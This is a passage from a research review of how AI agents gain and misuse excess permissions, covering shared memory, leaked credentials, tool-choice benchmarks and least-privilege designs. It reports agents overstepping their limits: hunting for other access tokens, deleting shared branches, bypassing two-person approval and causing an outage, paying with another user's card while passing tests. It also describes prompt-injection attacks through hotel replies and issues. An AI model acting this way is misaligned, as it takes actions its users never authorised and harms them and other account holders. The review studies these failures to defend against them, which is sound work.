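Even an agent that uses the right credentials for every request can give information to the wrong person. Suppose Priya asks for a report on engineers' pay. The agent reads the salaries with her credentials and saves a summary in its long-term memory. The next day Tom asks what engineers earn. The agent answers from the summary without querying the salary database, which would have denied him access.

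An agent's memory can therefore recreate the union of permissions that separate credentials avoid. The agent handles each request with only one person's permissions, but its shared memory gradually fills with information that different people allowed it to read. The agent's permissions, G, include access to this memory.

This can happen even if the agent never copies a protected document. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves the methods and settings that work well in one member's crystallography experiments. When another member asks what the group is working on, the agent may use those notes and reveal the first member's unpublished research.

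Parkinson and colleagues deal with this inside a single session by making some effects of access outlast the permission. Once an agent has read sensitive data, the system treats the session as containing sensitive data until it discards the agent's whole context, even if the agent gives up the permission earlier. The method assumes that memory and caches are discarded too, and it can't track information passed to an unrelated person or program.

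A shared channel causes the same problem even if the agent has no memory. If Priya asks for the salary report in a group chat that includes Tom, the agent may correctly use her credentials and then post the report where he can read it. To prevent this, the system would have to limit the agent to the intersection of the permissions of everyone in the channel. Priya and Tom have only the handbook in common, so the agent could discuss only the handbook there. In a channel with hundreds of members, it might be limited to information that the whole company can see.

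*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a shared agent may see more than any one of its users and has to decide what to reveal to whom. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested such decisions in 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares an agent system. The agent might need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task could be completed without revealing anything inappropriate, but even the most advanced models tested failed to reliably filter information or restrict it to the right people.

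Giving each user a separate agent with separate data greatly reduced these violations, but mainly because the agents shared less information overall. They also completed fewer tasks correctly. Adding memory made the agents better at leaving out information irrelevant to the task, but they also shared more information with users who shouldn't have had it.

### Memory with access rules

One way to protect a shared memory is to give the model the access rules and let it decide what to reveal. *GateMem* (2026) tested this with long simulated histories from four settings, in which many people add to one memory and later ask questions. The agent had the rules and the identity of the person asking. In a medical case, for example, the rules let a family member learn the time of an appointment but not the test results.

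The table shows results for GPT-5.4. In each cell, the first figure is the share of legitimate questions the agent answered properly, and the second is the share of improper requests it handled wrongly, by revealing protected information or failing to refuse or withhold it. The agent received the full history, a selection of relevant passages, or a selection that took account of the requester and the access rules.

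| Setting | Full history | Selected passages | Selection using access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91% / 10% | 65% / 25% | 37% / 11% |
| Office | 90% / 34% | 74% / 30% | 76% / 20% |
| Education | 86% / 13% | 33% / 13% | 22% / 9% |
| Household | 73% / 17% | 51% / 19% | 39% / 15% |

Adding the access rules to the selection reduced violations in all four settings, but it also reduced useful answers in three. In the medical setting, it led to no fewer violations than providing the full history, and the agent answered fewer than half as many legitimate questions. With every method, the agent still handled at least 9% of improper requests wrongly, which is far too many for a hospital or a payroll department.

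Ordinary software can enforce some rules before anything reaches the model. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that checks access in its search index, so that other users' searches can't return private notes. It also describes an earlier design, Collaborative Memory (2025), which separates private and shared stores and tracks which users and agents may use what. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) attaches a simple visibility label to each item. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with simulated users in which any one of three measures could block leaks from a pooled memory: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner, or checking who owns what a search returns.

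These checks work only if the labels are right and the software uses them. If AIM's system labels Priya's salary summary as shared, it will give the summary to Tom whenever he asks. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found another confused deputy, a memory service that leaked data because it identified each caller but ignored that identity when it returned data.

If a note combines several sources, a safe rule would let people read it only if they may read all of those sources. Payroll staff could then read a summary based on the handbook and the salary database, but Tom could not. As an agent combines more sources, fewer people can read its notes, so sharing the memory becomes less useful.

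Access rules also can't prevent errors when a note that everyone may read is wrong for some of them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent remembers this and later gives a wrong patient count to a colleague who means the previous calendar year. Such notes changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of test runs. The researchers designed the notes to conflict with the later tasks, so these figures don't show how often this happens in practice. Removing personal conventions before saving the notes reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system, but only from 71% to 33% in one of two hospital databases.

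### Other people's passwords in memory

Memory gives an agent the union of its users' permissions most directly when it stores their passwords. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), using AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users. They put 763 past logins in one shared memory and gave the agent the five notes that seemed most relevant to each task. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the memory by user reduced it to zero.

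The agents rarely used the other users' logins. One model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. In a harder case, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login with somebody else's and presented it as the user's record. All seven models they tested used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs, and changed something in it in up to 43% of runs. Two of the models had each used the wrong account in 31 of 35 runs. When the user's own login was restored beside the other one, one of these two models used the wrong account in one run and the other in none.

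Naming the owner in each note also reduced misuse, from 92 of 305 runs to one across several models and two sets of tasks. A modest drawback was that each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins. The wording also mattered. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line stopped all misuse by Grok 4.7 but hardly affected gpt-oss-120b, which still used the wrong account in 28 of 35 runs.

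If the note named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. The name therefore has to come from the login system, which records whom the agent was serving, rather than from the agent's own account of the session. Because another user's password still reaches the model, So and colleagues regard naming owners as a supplement to access control.

Checking whether the agent completed its task can miss this kind of misuse. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official test while using another user's account. In one, it bought the earbuds its user had asked for and paid with the other user's saved card.

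## What agents do with permissions a task does not need

Excess permissions can cause harm even without an attacker, because an agent may use them on its own initiative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A user asked another agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

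*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented failures involving deployed AI agents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. We can't tell from public incident records how often this happens, because nobody reports the runs where nothing goes wrong.

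Let X be the set of permissions an agent uses while it does task t. The agent can use only what it holds, so

X − N(t) ⊆ G − N(t).

An audit of the account measures the excess permissions the agent holds (the right-hand side). Experiments on agents' behaviour measure how often the agent uses any of them (the left-hand side). If a system cut G down to N(t), the agent could not use excess permissions, whatever it tried. Otherwise, whether it uses them depends on its choices.

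### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. They built 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, health care and government. Each scenario gave the agent one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three tools were ordinary, and three had more authority or wider effects. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

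In one scenario, a user wants to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent calls an ordinary enrolment tool, which returns a temporary error. Instead of retrying or using either of the other two ordinary tools, the agent uses an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment through without the usual checks. The student is enrolled, so a test that measured only task completion would count this run as a success.

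Yang and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The overall figures below are averages of the published rates for each kind of risk, weighted by the number of scenarios. The last two columns cover scenarios where the powerful tools used an administrator's authority, and those where they affected more people or systems than the task required.

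| Model | All scenarios | Administrator's authority | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
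| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Several of these companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

Temporary failures caused many of the violations. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It chose one in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed, so 48 of its 53 violations followed an error. The errors, such as a lost connection, were unrelated to permissions, so more authority wouldn't normally fix them.

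The test made such failures unusually common. Every ordinary tool failed the first time the agent called it and worked the second time, while the powerful tools always worked. So an agent that switched from one ordinary tool to another got a new error each time, although a single retry would have worked. In real work, where most calls succeed, the same agents would probably use powerful tools less often.

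### Instructions and training

Yang and colleagues also told agents to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced violations, but the effect weakened once ordinary tools had failed. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) ran the same benchmark on another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Telling the model to respect least privilege lowered its violation rate only from 45.2% to 41.2%.

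Ordinary safety training was no more reliable. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. The first model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a legitimate task, and the model has to learn which tool to use for it rather than whether to refuse.

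Training aimed at that choice worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on 1,994 example runs, then trained them further with rewards that were highest for finishing with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.02%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B reached 18.93%. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

However, the ordinary tools in the practice tasks also failed once and then worked, so the models could have improved partly by learning to retry, without learning much about privileges. The benchmark also contains no task that requires a powerful tool, so a model that never used one could score perfectly even if it would give up on real work that needs more authority.

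Tu and Tu included tasks that need different amounts of authority. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 simulated tasks using a command line and MCP tools. A separate program examined each action before and after it ran. It scored the action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and making lasting changes. For each task, the researchers set a sufficient level of each kind. If r is that level and z is the highest level the agent reached, the excess is

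max(z − r, 0).

Suppose the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix. This doesn't require changing any data, so r = 0 for changing data. If the agent edits the code and the edit scores 0.5, the excess is 0.5. If the user had asked the agent to apply the fix, r might be 0.5, and the same edit would involve no excess. Using less of one kind of authority doesn't offset excess in another.

After training, Tu and Tu tested the model on 500 new tasks, in 2,896 runs. A run counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task, gathered enough evidence, left everything in the required state and used no excess authority. The safe success rate rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. The share of runs with excess-authority events fell from 4.56% (132 runs) to 0.79% (23 runs).

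Most of the gain in safe success came from completing more tasks. Judging from the counts, the model completed about 69% of runs before training and 99% afterwards, while excess-authority events fell by less than 4 percentage points. The share of completed runs with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%, which is a better measure of what the model learned about permissions.

The 98.48% also comes from the best of three training attempts, and Tu and Tu ran the full evaluation only on that version. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the untrained model achieved 61.65% safe success, and the three trained versions achieved 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%. Training clearly helped all three times, but someone who repeated it once might get a considerably lower score.

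The restraint also transferred poorly to the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where the trained model's rate was 45.0% and the untrained model's was 45.2%. With the least-privilege instruction, the rates were 37.9% and 41.2%, respectively. After Tu and Tu trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, its rate fell to 38.05% without the instruction and 26.65% with it.

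### Why the rates differ so much

Before training, the same model used excess authority in 4.56% of runs in Tu and Tu's test and 45.2% of scenarios in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Every scenario in the benchmark offered three unnecessarily powerful tools and made the ordinary ones fail. Tu and Tu did not set up all their tasks this way, and some tasks legitimately required high authority. Their standard prompt also instructed the model to respect least privilege, while the benchmark's did not, and their 4.56% covers only runs that completed the task. The two rates therefore don't show that one group of agents was safer than the other.

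The contrast is even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had the lowest rate in Yang and colleagues' study, about 3%, but *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that it exceeded its authority in 57.1% of runs. Each of the paper's 648 scenarios contains a permitted way to do the task and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorised to take. In one, an agent that already has the details it needs for an email also searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

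Cao and colleagues deliberately selected scenarios in which agents were likely to overreach. They tried each one eight times with two other models, and accepted it automatically only if at least two runs crossed the boundary. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. For 86.18% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without crossing the boundary, so most of the overreach was avoidable. However, when reviewers manually checked 20 scenarios, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%.

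A low rate can also mean that an agent accomplishes little. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its authority in only 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of all runs. These tests are useful for comparing models under the same conditions if they also report completed tasks, but they can't predict how often a company's agent will misuse its permissions.

### Why training does not replace outside limits

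Even the best model that Tu and Tu trained used excess authority in 0.79% of runs. If that rate held in deployment and runs were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 tasks would be 55%. An attacker could raise the rate by choosing inputs that mislead the model. Removing the permission from the account prevents its use, with or without an attacker.

Tu and Tu therefore recommend training as a supplement to permission checks and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Training makes the agent less likely to request unnecessary authority, but can't guarantee that it won't. It also makes strict limits less disruptive, because an agent that rarely tries to exceed them will have fewer actions blocked.

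### One add-on, two tasks

Outside limits are harder to set when an action is excessive for one task but necessary for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agent skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for the model with scripts it can run. One such skill analyses code repositories. It has to collect details of the computer's setup and send its report to a configured address when the user asks for that, but both actions are excessive when the user only wants a local summary of risky changes.

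In this report's terms, the skill pools the actions that its tasks need. Other skills contain actions that no stated purpose justifies. One skill for tracking work sessions on the user's own computer also sends its reports, network settings and command history to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service.

The SkillScope program maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, then generates user requests that would trigger them. It checks whether each request authorises a suspicious action, and replays the task without that action to see whether the task still succeeds. An action is excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or the task succeeds without it. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, the program found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the others.

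The program confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) and in 7,033 of 16,743 generated requests (42%). It generates requests to test actions it already suspects, so the 42% doesn't show how often ordinary requests trigger excessive actions. Of the 6,590 skills, 5,541 had excessive actions in their written instructions and 1,498 had them in their code, with some in both, so a scan of the code alone would miss most of these skills.

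When Wu and colleagues deleted the excessive actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. Some tasks needed the deleted actions, and deletion can also break code that depends on them. When they instead made each action conditional on the user's request, all 249 tasks still worked, and cases in which an action went beyond the task fell from 472 to 54. Many of these conditions are written instructions that the model has to interpret, which helps explain why some excess remained.

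### How users give agents more authority

Claude Code can ask the user before it runs a command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The approval rate alone can't show whether users were careless. Suppose two users each approve 930 of 1,000 requests. The first gets 70 dangerous requests and refuses exactly those, so makes no mistakes. The second gets 140 dangerous requests but chooses which 70 to refuse at random, so about 130 dangerous commands run.

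Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives better evidence. By then the approval rate was 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

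The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

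Approving one command doesn't normally give the agent lasting authority, but users can write rules that approve future commands automatically. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A rule that a user writes to avoid interruptions during one task can also apply to later tasks.

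The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. This is the closest evidence here of growth over time, but the population of users was changing, so it doesn't show that any one user's rules became broader. Similarly, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code act without approval throughout about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. People may become more trusting with experience, or those who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to keep using it.

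Agents can also create excess permissions while setting up accounts for others. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated check blocked this. Otherwise, somebody else's account would have kept the excess permissions after Claude finished its task.

### What organisations report

Surveys of organisations suggest that overreach is common, but their percentages depend heavily on the questions asked. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the results: 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact from an agent acting out of scope, and about 36% had caught a near miss. Together these make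 up the 65% in the title.

TechInformed quotes the wording as acting outside the agent's "intended scope or authorized access", which covers both misusing a permission the agent held and reaching something it had no permission to use. A company with one incident among thousands of agents counts the same as one with incidents every day. The sample also included organisations that were still only evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. With 202 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

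In the survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61% were confident without following that practice. Cequence benefits from publicising this gap, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate it, since it reflects badly on their own organisations.

A larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, found that 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. This does not necessarily mean that permissions grew, as Zorz (2026) presents it in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, because an agent can have the same permissions as before and use them without asking. About a quarter of respondents reported that AI had reached data it shouldn't have seen, and similar shares reported unapproved connections and unapproved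 actions. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter of respondents chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, fewer than chose any other control.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had agents that exceeded their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The EMA figure of 65% came out later the same year, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference isn't evidence of an increase.

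### Whether agents' permissions creep over time

No published study appears to have followed the same agents' permissions over months or years, or measured how fast they grow. Cao and colleagues use the word "drift", but they mean overreach within a single run. The idea that agents' permissions creep is therefore an inference from the known causes of creep and from the growth seen in some human accounts and apps.

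Agents can easily be left with permissions they no longer need. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. It calls the result privilege drift. In the EMA survey, organisations had paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and many had not cleaned up afterwards, although the agents had credentials and access to live systems. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

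Some influences limit the permissions agents have. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes, though they still tended to grant too many. Claude Code's automated mode ignores users' broadest approval rules, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

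To measure creep, researchers would have to record G and U for the same agents at several dates and check whether G − U, the excess from accumulation, grew. Data on G alone would be ambiguous, as it was for Android apps.

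## Limiting permissions to one task at a time

An organisation can limit an agent to the permissions of its current task by using a separate agent for each task, or by giving a single agent new credentials whenever a task begins. With separate agents, the agent that summarises issues for the software firm in the earlier examples would never hold permission to write code. With new credentials, the firm's single agent could write code while repairing a build but not while summarising issues. Either design would reduce G to N(t) and remove the excess from pooling, if the firm knew N(t) when each task began.

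The designs differ in what carries over between tasks. A single agent may keep its memory and conversation, so an instruction hidden in an issue can still influence it an hour later, when it has permission to write code. If the firm uses a separate agent to write the summary and then deletes that agent, the hidden instruction disappears too, unless the agent copied it into the summary.

### A new agent for each task

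*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which creates a temporary agent for each task. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outside services directly. Suppose the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris. A filter selects the personal details that the trip requires and gives them to a temporary agent, which contacts the airlines and hotels. A firewall checks that agent's incoming and outgoing messages against fixed rules. A second filter checks the results before the persistent agent sees them, and the system then deletes the temporary agent. If a hotel's reply contains a hidden instruction to send the user's social security number, the temporary agent can't do so, because the first filter didn't give it the number.

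Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The attacks were instructions to do something malicious before the agent's real task. The table shows the average results across the four areas.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
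| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Model selects the tools for each task | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The 58.84% figure is the share of tasks completed under attack, although the paper's text gives it as the attack success rate without a defence.

The middle row shows a simple way to limit one agent to one task. Before starting, the model lists the tools it expects to need, and the system removes the others. This stopped most attacks, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, partly because the system removed tools that would have helped. AgentSandbox avoided most of that loss, but it combines temporary agents with two filters and a firewall. The main comparison doesn't test the temporary agents alone, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from separating the tasks.

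### New credentials for the same agent

*Progent* (2025) describes a program that checks each tool call against a policy. A language model can write the policy from the user's request and revise it as results come in. Revision helps when a task needs more access than expected, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result could loosen the policy. It also warns that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent as widening a policy only with approval. If so, the protection depends on whoever approves the change.

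A policy can also limit the details of an action. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to give other programs limited access to a user's account. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that the standard typically grants permission for a whole type of operation, such as transferring money. Their system, PAuth, treats a request as permission for only the operations needed to carry it out faithfully, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. A hijacked agent then can't send the money to somebody else, and the user doesn't have to approve amounts that the agent works out along the way. Working out which operations to permit is harder when a request is vague. If the user writes "pay Bob what I owe him", the system has to determine the amount, and possibly which Bob.

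Even N(t) pools the permissions of a task's separate steps. An agent that repairs a build needs to read the logs at the start and write code at the end, but per-task credentials let it do both throughout. AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step, as Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

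*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which a planner writes all the steps before the agent reads any outside text. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent can use only the calculator during the first step. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can still tamper with the data passed between steps. For example, an agent told to summarise a web page and email the summary to the chief executive could follow the plan and still send the attacker's text. If the work reveals a new need, the planner has to make a new plan after the agent has read outside text.

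### How well a program can predict what a task needs

All these methods depend on an estimate of N(t). Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both kinds of error in such estimates. A language model generated the data, which consist of 600 tasks at an imaginary company with six departments. Each task has a description and a list of the permissions it needs, from a set of 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the list from the description, and tested it on the other 100.

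Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the weights total 31. The baseline is an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task.

| Limits applied | Share of risk weight removed | Tasks that lacked a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier removed about three times as much as the role limits did, but it left nearly a quarter of tasks without something they needed. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. Tasks without the access they need would fail, or the agent would have to ask for more. If a person answers those requests, the system depends on human approval, which Claude Code's users nearly always gave.

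The percentages for risk removed can mislead because they also count needed permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that removed every permission would score 100%. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4% only because the role limits removed permissions that two tasks needed.

No system could have removed more than about 85% of the permissions by risk weight without taking something a task needed. With both limits, each task kept permissions with an average weight of 4.85, of which 0.53 was unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least the other 4.32. But 23 of them also lacked permissions they needed, which adds at least 0.23 to the average. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.55 out of 31. The combined system removed about 98% of the excess by risk weight, but the headline figure of 84.4% shows neither this nor the harm to the 23 tasks.

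An agent that holds every permission in the company is also an extreme baseline. When the baseline was an agent that holds its department's role, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining weight. If at least one task in the department needs each permission in the role, nearly all of that 78.3% is excess from pooling, and the rest is needed permissions that the classifier removed by mistake.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block actions. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At the most cautious setting, precision was 0.94, but 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission. The most permissive setting lowered that share to 16%, with a precision of 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and six examples,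 lowered it to 10% at its most permissive setting, but its precision was 0.70.

Noyan blames much of the remaining error on permissions that are too broad. The right to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive data, accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. Splitting it might reduce unnecessary grants, but the missing permissions were spread almost evenly over 12 types, so no single change would fix them.

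The test is also easier than real use in two ways. The classifier was trained on tasks from the same six departments, and every test task was legitimate. An attacker who can alter a task's description could get the classifier to grant more permissions.

As a safeguard for when the classifier fails, Noyan tested rules that forbid certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites. With the classifier working, the rules removed nothing. Without it, they removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the risk weight in three departments' roles and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The roles contained both permissions in a forbidden pair, so the rules removed one even from tasks that would never have used the other, which accounted for 56 of the 57 blocked tasks. A rule that blocked one permission only after an agent had used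 the other should have let those 56 proceed, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

### Borrowing permissions during a task

Noyan's system chooses permissions before the work starts. Under elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, an agent starts with few permissions and borrows others as it needs them. A program called the issuer lends the permissions and enforces the limits, whatever the agent does.

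| Part of the system | Rule | Setting in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent always holds these permissions, at no cost | Read issues in two public repositories |
| Outer limit | The agent can't borrow anything beyond this unless the owner changes the policy | Read and write code in 50 repositories, and propose changes |
| Forbidden combinations | One session may never bring certain properties together | Untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things |
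| Leases | Each borrowed permission expires | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | Borrowing uses up units every minute, and when none are left the agent loses everything it borrowed | 600 units, refilled at 5 per minute |

The cost per minute is

s × Σ hw,

where the sum covers all the permissions the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and is higher for requests that closely follow others. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

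Suppose the agent has to repair a build in a public repository. Its baseline already exposes it to untrusted text, because anyone can write a public issue. Borrowing permission to read the code therefore uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write permission also lets the agent change things, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent instead held only the read permission for 14 minutes, borrowed the write permission for another six and then returned both, it would use 93.

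In a second example, the agent reads a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. It then tries to publish the code by proposing a change to a public repository, but the issuer refuses because the session already contains untrusted text and sensitive data. This refusal prevents the leak, since the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

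All these figures come from a simulation. Parkinson and colleagues chose its settings to show how the model behaves, so the results aren't evidence that the model would work in practice.

The budget guarantees a limit on borrowing if every route to the resources goes through the issuer. An agent that starts with 600 units and gains 5 per minute can use at most 900 in an hour. That could be enough for 15 read permissions for the whole hour if nothing raised the number of units each one uses. But copying a secret can take seconds, so limiting the time doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Forbidding the combination can also block legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository would need the owner to approve an exception or a trusted way to transfer it.

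Parkinson and colleagues also hope that agents will choose lower-cost actions if they can see the costs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this idea with eight models on the 544 scenarios in which agents could choose unnecessarily powerful tools. They labelled each tool with the type of access it used and a cost from 1 to 10. This reduced the share of scenarios in which a model used a powerful tool too early by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. But most models still used a powerful tool after trying the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to respect least privilege worked better, and in the best case the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The costs were fixed and there was no budget, so the test doesn't show how agents would respond to costs that change with what they have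 borrowed.

### How the baseline can grow again

Repeatedly borrowing the same permission is a nuisance, so elastic least privilege suggests that the owner permanently add a permission to the agent's baseline if the agent borrowed it in at least θ of its last n tasks. This could bring back the excess permissions that borrowing was meant to prevent.

Suppose n = 20 and θ = 8, and the software firm's agent has recently summarised issues 12 times and repaired builds 8 times. It borrowed permission to write code for every repair, so the system suggests adding that permission to the baseline. If the owner agrees, the agent will also hold the permission during every summary. This excess comes from pooling, because the repairs still need the permission.

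The rule can also cause excess permissions to accumulate, because it counts the permissions the agent borrowed, not the ones its tasks needed. The tests of tool choice showed that agents often turn to more powerful tools after a temporary error. If the agent borrowed an administrator's permission after such errors in eight tasks, the system would suggest making it permanent even if no task had needed it.

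The system also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time. But these permissions no longer have a price to discourage unnecessary use, and using one unnecessarily now and then makes it look needed.

Parkinson and colleagues require the owner to approve each added permission, and suggest a separate policy on which permissions an agent may borrow but never keep. They acknowledge that permissions can accumulate even when each addition is reasonable. The owner is in much the same position as managers who review employees' access, and has the same reasons to approve.

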